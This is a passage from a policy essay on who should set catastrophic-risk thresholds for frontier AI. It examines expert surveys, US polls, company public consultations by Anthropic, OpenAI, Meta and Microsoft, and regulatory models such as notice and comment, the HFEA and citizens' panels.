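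The score for governments and companies together is close to zero because opposing answers roughly cancelled out. At most about 22% of respondents were neutral, since the statement was not among the five with the most neutral answers and the fifth of those drew about 22%.

Panels were the clear favourite, perhaps partly because the statement gave every group a seat, so nobody had much reason to object. It didn't specify who would win if the companies on a panel wanted a looser limit than everyone else. Panel members would also represent organisations and interests rather than mirror the population, as members of a citizens' panel would.

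None of the survey's five statements described companies deciding after taking public input into account, or governments deciding after consulting companies. The score of −1.43 is for companies acting alone, so it doesn't measure what the experts thought of companies deciding with public input.

The experts also rated whose input should inform thresholds. Research institutions scored +1.43, civil society organisations +1.28, intergovernmental organisations +1.19, AI companies +1.12, the people most affected +1.04 and the general public +0.66. The experts thus wanted companies to advise on thresholds, although they opposed letting them decide alone. They also favoured input from the public, but less than from any other group, and some worried that ordinary people lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. Academics were the largest group of respondents, at about 26%, which may have raised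 the score for research institutions.

The experts had only mild preferences among methods for choosing a tolerable risk, but they felt strongly about conflicts of interest. The statement that these conflicts can influence how thresholds are set scored +1.54, the second-highest score in the survey. The statement that companies may play down risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold scored +1.44. Respondents still moderately agreed (+0.79) that companies should assess whether their own systems exceed thresholds, but they preferred accredited third parties (+1.28). Many apparently objected less to companies checking a model than to companies setting the threshold.

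#### Where the private sector differed

Schuett and colleagues list the five statements on which private-sector respondents differed most from the rest. None of them concerns who should set thresholds.

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | +0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | +0.52 |
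| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | +0.50 | +1.33 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | +0.67 | +1.46 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.08 | +0.70 |

Two of these measures would bring more outside scrutiny, so self-interest could explain some of the gap. But people in industry may also have had good technical reasons to distrust compute as a metric. The comparison is also fragile, because all five private-sector averages are multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests they may come from as few as 12 people. "Private sector" is a broad label too, since the participants who agreed to be named included staff of the consultancy PwC as well as Google and Microsoft.

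#### How far the results reach

The 166 participants are not a random sample of experts. Invitations went to 268 members of a network that advises the OECD on AI policy and 111 AI researchers from outside it, and more than half of those invited did not take part. About 61% of the respondents who named their country lived in the United States, Britain or France. All questions were optional, and none was about whether thresholds were a good idea. The answers also predate the California and New York laws and the American government's first attempts to stop a model, which could have improved or worsened respondents' opinions of governments.

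The team also ran an open consultation on an OECD website from July to October 2024. Its 45 participants could answer six open-ended questions. Twelve stressed expert assessment as a way to set thresholds, and eight stressed public consultation. But the team didn't ask directly who should decide, and one question covered only approaches that "governments or companies" could use. The participants also weren't typical members of the public. They included Lennart Heim and Sara Hooker, who had each written or co-written one of the three papers that participants recommended most often.

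### Polls on who should make the rules

Polls reach a much wider group, though recent polls on who should make or enforce AI safety rules cover only the United States. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) is one of the most useful because it covers disagreements between the government and AI companies about safety. The polling firm surveyed 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, while Fable 5 was offline. Of these, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say in such disagreements, 16% preferred the companies, and 35% were not sure.

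On 10 and 11 June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between government-led and company-led safety standards. 62% chose government-led standards and 24% chose company-led ones. The institute recruited from online panels that people choose to join, and the report's title suggests that it was arguing for a position. However, it published the full wording of its questions and usually presented each option with the strongest objection to it.

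Other polls let people divide responsibility among several bodies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, found that Americans wanted companies and government to manage AI together and tended to doubt that companies would do so responsibly alone. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from October, asked people to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency with 33%. AI companies and an international organisation each got 21%, and 17% of people trusted none of the listed bodies.

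Independent experts did even better in a Gallup poll of US adults. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72% wanted such experts to test AI systems before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for each company. This offers only tentative support for private regulators, because "independent" is an attractive word and neither poll's published results show who people thought should appoint or pay the experts.

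In a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead over the states. But in the AI Policy Institute's poll, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

### How the wording changes the answer

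Verasight asked the same adults two similar questions on the same days. In response, 80% said the federal government should have authority to block an AI system "found to pose a risk", but only 49% chose the government when asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute. At least 31% therefore supported the power to block without choosing the government to have the final say.

In the first question, somebody has already found a risk, so respondents skip the hardest part of the decision. The question also doesn't specify how large the risk must be. The second question states the disagreement and lets people answer that they are not sure, which a third of them did. A politician could accurately quote either figure, and the two would leave very different impressions.

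Support for the industry varies even more between polls:

| Role for the industry | Support | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Each company creates its own rules | 16% | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall |
| Companies have the final say in safety disputes with government | 16% | Verasight |
| Companies, not government, lead on safety standards | 24% | AI Policy Institute |
| Companies work together on shared rules | 53% | Gallup, in Vigers and Lall |
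| The tech industry has "a great deal" of responsibility | 54% | Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) |

In Gallup's poll, 53% chose shared industry rules and 54% chose government rules. These total more than 100%, so at least 7% chose both, and the overlap could be far larger. Some supporters of industry rules may see them as an addition to the law. The Fox News question, which 1,002 registered voters answered in May 2026, is also ambiguous because it uses the word "responsibility". Someone who wants companies to pay for the damage they cause could give them a great deal of responsibility without wanting them to write the rules.

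Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. An earlier Fox News poll, of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, made people choose one overseer. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that the tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%. The industry finished first because the poll divided government into three options, which together drew 61%, almost exactly the share that chose government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's poll.

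The institute also found that support for banning local data centres depended on the alternative offered. Support was 57% among voters when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but fell to 38% when it was data centres with safety rules. Similarly, a poll on thresholds would probably find more support for government licensing if the only other option were no rules than if it also offered independent testing.

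Sponsors can exploit these effects. In September 2026 a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed, commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that voters of both parties thought the American public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. If the question used similar words, it was loaded, because few people would side with the billionaires. The finding also doesn't show how the public would make these decisions.

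### Worry about AI is a different question

Some of the best-known polls of autumn 2026 measured how people feel about AI's speed or danger. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who share these concerns may disagree about whether Congress or engineers would handle the danger better.

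Quinnipiac also found that 86% would require companies to meet "independent safety standards" even if this slowed development. This bears more directly on who should decide, but the standards could come from an agency, a private regulator or a body like the one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The finding that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies does more to weaken the case for self-governance.

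The public has little confidence in government either. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The figure fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, so many respondents were probably judging the administration in office. A licensing law would outlast that administration, and people who support the law now might like it less under the next one.

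People can want the government to have the final say and still expect it to do the job badly, without contradicting themselves. They may trust companies even less, or think that voters can replace a bad government but not a company's bad chief executive.

### What a majority preference proves

The Business Times' opinion article *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally* (November 2026) argues that the midterm elections gave the new Congress a mandate for stronger oversight of AI. But it also attributes the Democrats' victory to the cost of living, the war in Iran and corruption. In Navigator Research's October poll, only 21% of respondents put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. The election result is therefore hard to read as an instruction about safety thresholds. Congress doesn't need a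 special mandate to pass an AI law, though, since voters elect it to legislate on everything.

The polls undermine one possible defence of self-governance, that the public has quietly consented to it. Support for giving companies control instead of government ranges from 16% to 28%, depending on the question. Someone who wants companies to set thresholds alone therefore has to argue that they would produce better results. Opinion polls cannot refute that argument, because a majority can be wrong about who is competent.

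Many respondents say they know little about the subject. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) tries to reduce this problem by describing the competing approaches to respondents before asking for their views. A citizens' panel would give its members far more time to learn.

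However, ignorance matters less for some questions than for others. People need no knowledge of virology to object when a company judges the safety of a product it wants to sell, but they would need to know much more to say whether an added 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a deadly attack is too high. The published results of these polls contain no such number. A government could cite the 62% who prefer government-led standards as some support for its authority, but not as guidance on where to set the limit.

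Nor can an American majority speak for people at risk in other countries, whom none of these pollsters asked.

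## When companies consult the public

The polls don't show how much danger people would accept, so a company that wanted to set its thresholds with public input would have to ask people itself. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft have all consulted the public about AI since 2023, and their record is a good test of the proposal that industry should write the rules and take public opinion into account.

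### From being informed to holding a veto

Sherry Arnstein's 1969 article *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power they give citizens. Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in its urban programmes. The examples in the right-hand column apply her ladder to safety thresholds.

| Rung, from the bottom | What citizens get | Example for a safety threshold |
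|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | A role that exists to win their approval | Users endorse a threshold the company has already chosen |
| Therapy | Help with their supposedly mistaken attitudes | The company holds meetings to calm people's fears |
| Informing | Facts, but no real chance to reply | The company publishes its safety framework |
| Consultation | A hearing, but no assurance that it will matter | The company surveys people about tolerable risk |
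| Placation | A chance to advise, while others keep the right to decide | Citizens sit on a panel that the company can overrule |
| Partnership | A share in the decision | The company and a citizens' panel must agree on a figure |
| Delegated power | The dominant say, or a veto | The panel can block a threshold it finds too loose |
| Citizen control | Full charge | Citizens set the threshold and the company obeys |

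Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation classes the bottom two rungs as non-participation, the middle three as tokenism, and the top three as citizen power. If industry consults the public but makes the final decision itself, the arrangement can't rank above placation, the highest rung of tokenism. The ladder measures only how much power citizens have, not whether an arrangement is acceptable. Citizens with full control could still make a reckless decision, or one that puts people in other countries at risk. But the ladder helps show how much power a company is offering when it promises to listen.

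### Letting people propose the rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles for their behavior. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested what would happen if the public wrote one. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023).

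*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a public consultation run on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The 1,002 participants matched American adults by age, gender, income and region, but the organisers screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant entries, 275 statements remained.

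The organisers wanted rules that people with different outlooks would support. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and each statement then received a score:

score = chance that a member of group A agrees × chance that a member of group B agrees.

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. The organisers chose that cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement with 99% and 60% support would score only 0.59, so a large majority could not simply outvote a smaller group.

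Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own. The first showed less bias across nine social categories and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This is useful evidence against the fear that public input would make a model worse, although the researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its principles.

The experiment had little visible effect on the product. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from this research to Claude's constitution, to encourage respect for disability rights. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the experiment, acknowledges that developers have an outsized role in choosing a model's values.

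Anthropic treats its current constitution for Claude as "the final authority" on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. In *Examining Constitutional AI*, written for the Integrity Institute, Skeadas, Levine and colleagues consider what it means to call such a document a constitution, and recommend that Anthropic cite international human rights law. The name suggests more public authority than the document has, because a country's constitution normally limits the people who govern under it, whereas Anthropic can rewrite Claude's.

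In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, to develop ways for the public to help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI's sample questions included how far an assistant should adapt to its user's views and when it should criticise public figures. The teams chose their own participants and methods, and one team had people talk in small groups over video. The grants produced methods that a company or government could use, but they gave the public no power over OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI had said at the outset that the results would not bind it, at least for the time being.

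### Asking people to judge a product

OpenAI later ran its own consultation on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. By February 2025 it had done pilot studies with about 1,000 people and said it wanted broader input (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a fuller attempt with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

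OpenAI gave each participant five to 20 prompts for which the best answer was a matter of opinion. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. An OpenAI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, so that researchers could see where its rankings differed from the public's.

People and the model agreed about 80% of the time. This is less impressive if OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, because random rankings would then agree half the time. OpenAI says it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, so some of the agreement may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

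Researchers, partly with the help of AI, turned these disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, deferred others, and rejected others as wrong in principle or impractical. They considered dangers that participants could not see when judging one answer at a time, such as whether a permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier, and that is a fair reason to overrule people. But OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank high in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules. The company also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI says it is still investing in this work.

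Meta gives participants more help forming an opinion. Its community forums use deliberative polling, in which people answer a survey, learn about the subject, discuss it in small groups and then answer the survey again. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab runs the forums with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, and publishes the results.

In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed AI chatbots in a Meta Community Forum, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the recruitment and reports the full results. A second forum on generative AI followed a year later, with 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, according to Meta. It was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users.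 Its two questions were how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Both questions assume that Meta will build such agents, so participants could influence the design more easily than they could object to building them.

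It is hard to tell what Meta changed as a result. Meta says that it uses the findings to "inform product and policy decisions", which does not commit it to following any of them. A Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company's commitment to using democratic input "is very real". Meta's governance director adds that the company shares the results so that other companies, researchers and governments can use them (Broxmeyer, 2024, *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*). A government could learn from the forums even if Meta ignored them.

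### Inviting comments on a draft

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models and gave the public six weeks to comment. It had already consulted academics and business partners and held public focus groups, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Among other things, the draft requires models to accept correction and shutdown and forbids them to help with biological weapons. Business customers and users can adjust a model's behaviour but cannot override these rules.

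Microsoft asked how to build the right values into its models, what "human flourishing" means in practice, which wording was too loose to test, and what happens when several AI agents interact. It also asked how to "accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. People who think progress is already too fast could say so in a comment, but the question presupposes that Microsoft should speed up. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, mentioned two other open questions: whether AI should respect a user's boundaries, and how it should treat someone in a sensitive state.

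Microsoft had not yet trained any models on the code, so comments could still make a difference. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, the company plans to publish what it learned and release a revised code by the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. However, people who answer an open invitation tend to have strong views or a business interest. The consultation also covered the code, not Microsoft's capability thresholds, which are in its separate Frontier Governance Framework.

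### Rules for behaviour and limits on risk

None of these consultations asked people how large a chance of catastrophe they would accept. OpenAI came closest in June 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans which AI risks mattered most. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* says the resulting list would inform the company's model tests and "release criteria".

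That pilot dealt with which harms should count, which is part of setting a threshold. But ranking epidemics above job losses does not settle whether a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million is acceptable. It is also unclear whether the list affected OpenAI's thresholds. Public concern is not among the five criteria the company's 2025 framework uses to prioritise risks.

The other consultations were about how a model should behave. People might all agree, for example, that a chatbot must never help anyone make a biological weapon. Even if the company trains its model to follow that rule and adds a filter, some attackers will get through. Unanimous support for the rule doesn't determine whether the remaining risk is low enough for the company to release the model, so someone still has to decide that.

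Companies also cannot settle disagreements about risk the way they settle disagreements about behaviour. OpenAI suggests that it might one day offer several default behaviours for people with different values. One adult could then read graphic fiction while another never saw any. But people cannot each choose their own risk of an epidemic, because everyone shares the same one.

Some of the methods would need to change as well. The organisers of Anthropic's consultation removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because they could not make a model do that by changing its constitution. They would probably have removed "Do not release a model that can help design a virus" too, since it is an instruction to the company rather than the chatbot. Their scoring formula would also have been poorly suited to choosing a number. If 90% of group A and 10% of group B would accept a risk of 1 in 10,000,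 and the rest of both groups would insist on 1 in a million, both figures would score 0.09, far below the cut-off, and the company would have to choose.

Consultations on behaviour can still affect risk. Under Microsoft's draft, models would weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the downsides of refusing legitimate requests. If the public persuaded Microsoft to refuse fewer questions about biology, the public would probably also be accepting slightly more risk. But people commenting on that balance cannot tell how much risk they are accepting, because the draft covers how to answer requests and gives no estimate of expected deaths.

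### What a legitimate consultation would need

A company could ask the public directly how much risk is tolerable. The answer would give people little reason to accept the company's threshold unless four conditions held.

Almost everyone will agree that a company should be careful, so a company consulting the public has to describe the harm, its estimated probability, the expected benefits, and what people would give up for more safety. For example, it might ask people to choose between releasing a medical model now, with an added yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and waiting six months for safeguards that would cut the risk to 1 in a million. People should also be able to answer that the company has no right to make this decision.

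A company that consults the public on safety thresholds would have to ask a fair sample of the people affected. A chatbot's users may be a reasonable group to ask about its tone, but an epidemic started with an AI's help could kill anyone. A perfect sample of humanity is impractical, and people in some countries cannot speak freely. But Meta's two forums on generative AI covered nine countries, so a company could do much better than asking only Americans.

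The company would also need to be required to follow the result or explain publicly, before it releases the model, why it will not. Otherwise it could use the answers it liked and ignore the rest. This is a weak requirement, because a company with good writers can always produce a plausible explanation. But it would give legislators, employees and journalists something specific to challenge before the model goes on sale.

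Finally, outsiders would have to check the consultation. Answers to polls about AI depend heavily on the wording, so a company that controls the wording could get the result it wanted without lying. An independent body should approve the questions and background material, see the raw answers, and later check whether the company kept its promises.

The consultations so far meet some of these conditions, but none meets all four.

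| Consultation | Asked about tolerable risk? | Fair sample of those affected? | Duty to follow or answer? | Outside checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | No | Partly: American adults familiar with AI | No | Partly: a non-profit helped run it, and the data are public |
| OpenAI's risk-ranking pilot, 2023 | Partly: which risks matter most | Partly: Americans only | No | Partly: a non-profit helped run it |
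| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | No | Varied by team | No: OpenAI called the results non-binding | Partly: outside teams ran the experiments |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | No | Partly: 19 countries, but only English readers | Partly: it reported changes it adopted and rejected | Partly: the data are public, but OpenAI staff decided |
| Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | No | Partly: samples from nine countries | No | Partly: Stanford helped run them and published the results |
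| Microsoft's draft code, 2026 | No | No: people chose whether to comment | Partly: it plans to publish what it learned | No: Microsoft judges the comments itself |

Meta's forums would probably be the easiest to adapt because they already give participants time to learn and a university publishes the results. Meta would have to change the question and promise to respond to the results.

Even a consultation that met all four conditions would leave the company with the final decision. That will not satisfy anyone who thinks only a government they can vote out has the right to expose them to a deadly risk. People who would accept a company's threshold until there is a law could use the conditions to help tell a serious consultation from a token one.

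A single company also cannot set a risk limit for society as a whole by consulting the public, because it would not know its own share of the total and its rivals could ignore the result. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could run a joint consultation and divide the total allowed risk among its members, but it could not assign shares to developers that didn't join.

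### The charge that consultation is cover

Critics can object that companies use consultation to justify decisions they have already made. A company can choose an uncontroversial subject, ask the public about it, make a few minor changes and describe its rules as democratic. Politicians may then conclude that the public already has a say and that a law is less urgent. Arnstein saw a similar danger in city programmes, where residents had merely "participated in participation" and officials had proof that they had gone through the motions.

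There is some evidence for this. OpenAI announced that people "largely agree" with its Model Spec, although the participants had never read it and one of OpenAI's own models did the comparison. Anthropic's known change to Claude's constitution, the principle on disability rights, was probably easy for the company to accept. Meta's forums may have improved the company's public image. *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8% of the 393 American participants thought AI had a positive impact before the 2023 forum, and more than 50% did afterwards. A critic might see this as Arnstein's "therapy", in which organisers treat people's doubts as the problem to fix. But people may also change their minds because they have learned something, and a small rise would be weak evidence of manipulation.

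Other evidence counts against the charge. OpenAI published its data and a long list of the study's limitations, including doubts about whether such an automated process is legitimate. Anthropic let researchers publish results in which a model trained on the public's principles was less biased than one trained on the company's own. A company that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to do either. But the objection can hold even if the companies meant well, because an honest consultation on how chatbots should behave can still leave people thinking they have had a say on catastrophic risk.

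Defenders of consultation reply that imperfect input is better than none while there is no law. Company staff decide every week how their models should behave. If 1,000 outsiders notice a mistake that the staff missed, the product improves, whatever the company's motives. Governments can also reuse the consultations' methods and data.

The reply is convincing for rules about behaviour, provided that nobody uses the consultation to argue against legislation. It is a much weaker defence of the companies' thresholds, because these consultations did not ask people how much catastrophic risk they would tolerate. A company could answer the charge that consultation is a cover by asking that question and then delaying a profitable model because the public wanted a stricter limit.

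## Ways to give the public a formal part in setting thresholds

A company that consults the public can still ignore the answer. Some people therefore want the law to require a regulator to hear citizens, give them seats or accept their decision. One argument for this starts from exposure to risk:

1. People exposed to a serious risk have a claim to a say in whether others may impose it.
2. Frontier AI exposes nearly everyone to a serious risk.
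3. Therefore nearly everyone has a claim to a say in how much of that risk to allow.

### Whether exposure gives people a claim

Democratic theorists such as Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas hold that people affected by a public decision should have some input into it. *The Right to AI* (2025) applies this principle to AI and warns that a small, unaccountable elite will govern the technology if the public does not participate.

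Being affected by a decision does not always entitle someone to a say in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice matters greatly to all of them, but none is entitled to a vote on it. The usual reply is that she is deciding about her own life, while a company that releases a dangerous model is deciding about other people's. This reply limits the argument for giving affected people a say to risks that nobody has a prior right to impose. A higher chance of an epidemic seems a clear example.

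A competent regulator could satisfy exposed people's claim to be safe without consulting them, as a sceptic might suggest, only if everyone agreed on how to trade deaths against benefits.

Whether the risk is "serious" for nearly everyone depends on how many people the disaster would kill. If the invented society that tolerates a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack killing 1,000 people has 60 million members, each member's chance of dying in one is about 1 in 600 million a year, far below the 1 in a million that British regulators call broadly acceptable. But if the disaster would kill everybody, each person's risk is the full 1 in 10,000, the British upper limit for members of the public. The argument is therefore strongest for the worst disasters. For smaller ones, its defenders have to argue that a thousand deaths at once is serious for a society even when each member's own risk is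 tiny.

### Whether elections already satisfy it

A formal part for the public could mean a vote, a hearing or a veto. Citizens of a democracy already have a vote, so if Parliament debated and passed a limit on AI risk, British voters would have had a say through the MPs they elected.

The laws passed so far in California and New York let developers choose how much risk to tolerate, so elected legislators there have left the decision to companies. Voters also have to weigh AI alongside taxes, crime and other issues when they choose a candidate. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) argues against leaving judgements about acceptable risk to providers, because their assessments depend partly on their own appetite for risk. It calls for both affected people and their elected policymakers to take part in the major value decisions.

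In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) sees Americans' distrust of both their government and technology companies as a reason to bring the public into the decision. This distrust does support involving the public, but it doesn't prove that an elected government must involve them.

Elections give people in other countries no say in the thresholds, even though an epidemic would cross borders. A Kenyan, for example, cannot vote in California. According to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*, a UN panel of 40 experts found that AI development is concentrated in a few countries and that many developing countries are effectively excluded. Their governments can restrict a model's sale at home but cannot stop an attacker abroad from using it.

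Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, call for a global citizens' assembly independent of both companies and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters do best by cooperating but give up if they expect someone to desert. Each laboratory or country might slow down if it could be sure that the others would. They argue that outside evaluators can't provide that assurance alone, because the laboratories hire them and define the risk thresholds they apply. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, report that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though its initial subject was climate change. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* presents a more modest plan to connect local deliberation to existing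 international forums.

A global assembly would give people in other countries a voice, but no army or court would enforce its decisions. It might also disappoint people who expect it to set strict thresholds, because countries that badly need cheap medical advice could reasonably tolerate more risk than rich countries.

### Notice and comment

Before making a rule, an American agency normally publishes a draft, gives the public a month or two to comment, and answers the important objections when it issues the final version. If it ignores a serious objection, a court can strike the rule down. Officials still choose the threshold, but they have to give reasons that a judge can examine. American law largely exempts export controls from this procedure, which is partly why the Commerce Department could take Fable 5 offline without following it.

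Anyone can comment, including people who want to flood the process. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments before it repealed rules requiring equal treatment of internet traffic. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had generated 8.5 million of them in support of the repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million opposing it.

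Even sincere comments seldom amount to a discussion. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) note in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that commenters state their views without engaging with anyone else's, and that agencies struggle to learn much from large numbers of near-identical comments.

British authorities sometimes supplement evidence-gathering with public deliberation. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), collected evidence from 760 people and institutions to prepare rules for AI in healthcare, while a charity ran deliberative sessions with the public. Participants wanted monitoring to continue after a product's launch and rules quick enough for patients to benefit. The findings went to a commission that advises the regulator.

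In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee proposed consulting the public on something much closer to a frontier threshold. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the committee wants a law to prohibit some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems, with the details of the prohibitions settled after public consultation. The public would then comment on where the prohibitions should begin.

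Consultation of some kind is fairly common. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examines how prepared 24 countries are to govern frontier AI, and one of its 22 indicators covers public participation. The assessors looked for five things:

- a public consultation on AI policy or law since 2024
- an official explanation of how the government handled the comments
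- official advice to the public about AI risks
- a national programme of AI education or training
- a channel for complaints about AI

A country needs all five to reach the top tier, and a consultation plus either the explanation or the complaints channel to reach the next. Nearly 40% of the countries reached one of those two tiers.

These criteria are easy to check but require little. A government could reach the top tier without changing its policy at all in response to the public, and two of the five items concern informing people rather than listening to them. The World Internet Conference also gives the public a limited role in its own plan for cooperation. The public would report problems, take part in risk communication and provide oversight, while governments would set the rules.

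### Lay members of a regulator

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) has licensed fertility clinics and embryo research since 1991. By law, its chair, its deputy chair and at least half of its members must be neither doctors nor scientists involved in the work it regulates. Lay members vote on policy alongside the specialists, which gives them power that people who only send in comments don't have.

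The HFEA inherited its best-known threshold. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around the fifteenth day a structure called the primitive streak appears, after which the embryo can no longer split into twins. The streak was a convenient marker, but it couldn't prove that research was acceptable on day 13 and wrong on day 16. Parliament made the limit law in 1990, and the HFEA enforces it.

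The HFEA later helped to change the law. In 2012 it consulted the public on mitochondrial donation, a technique that uses part of a donor's egg to prevent certain inherited diseases. It held workshops, commissioned a representative survey and invited open responses. The people who chose to respond were more hostile to the technique than those in the workshops and survey. The authority advised the government that there was broad support. In 2015 the House of Commons voted 382 to 128 to allow the technique, and by July 2025 doctors had reported the births of eight babies.

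An AI regulator built this way could have engineers to explain test results and lay members to help judge whether the remaining risk was tolerable. The weakness is that someone has to choose the lay members, and the people chosen may not be representative of the population. British ministers appoint the HFEA's lay members, who have tended to be accomplished people such as lawyers and, in one case, a retired bishop. They bring views from outside the profession but aren't a cross-section of the public. After years on the board, they may also come to think like the specialists, which could make them better informed but less useful as a check.

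### Citizens' panels chosen by lot

A citizens' panel avoids the problem of hand-picked members by using a lottery. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Organisers send thousands of invitations, and the people who accept form a pool. A computer then draws a panel at random from the pool, subject to quotas. A panel of 100 for Wisconsin might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and also 64 to 70 people without a college degree. The panel meets over several days.

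Denmark developed an early and influential version, the consensus conference. The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had created, wrote to a random sample of people and chose a panel of about 15 from those who applied. The panel spent two weekends preparing and drawing up questions. It then questioned experts at a public conference lasting several days and wrote a report, which the board sent to parliament.

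After the first conference, on gene technology in 1987, the Danish parliament excluded research on genetically modifying animals from a national biotechnology funding programme. After a later conference on irradiated food, it allowed irradiation only for dried spices. Both decisions closely followed the citizens' advice, though the panels had no legal power and it is hard to know what politicians would have done without them. The arrangement depended on political goodwill. The government withdrew the board's funding in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work.

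#### What happened to "GM Nation?"

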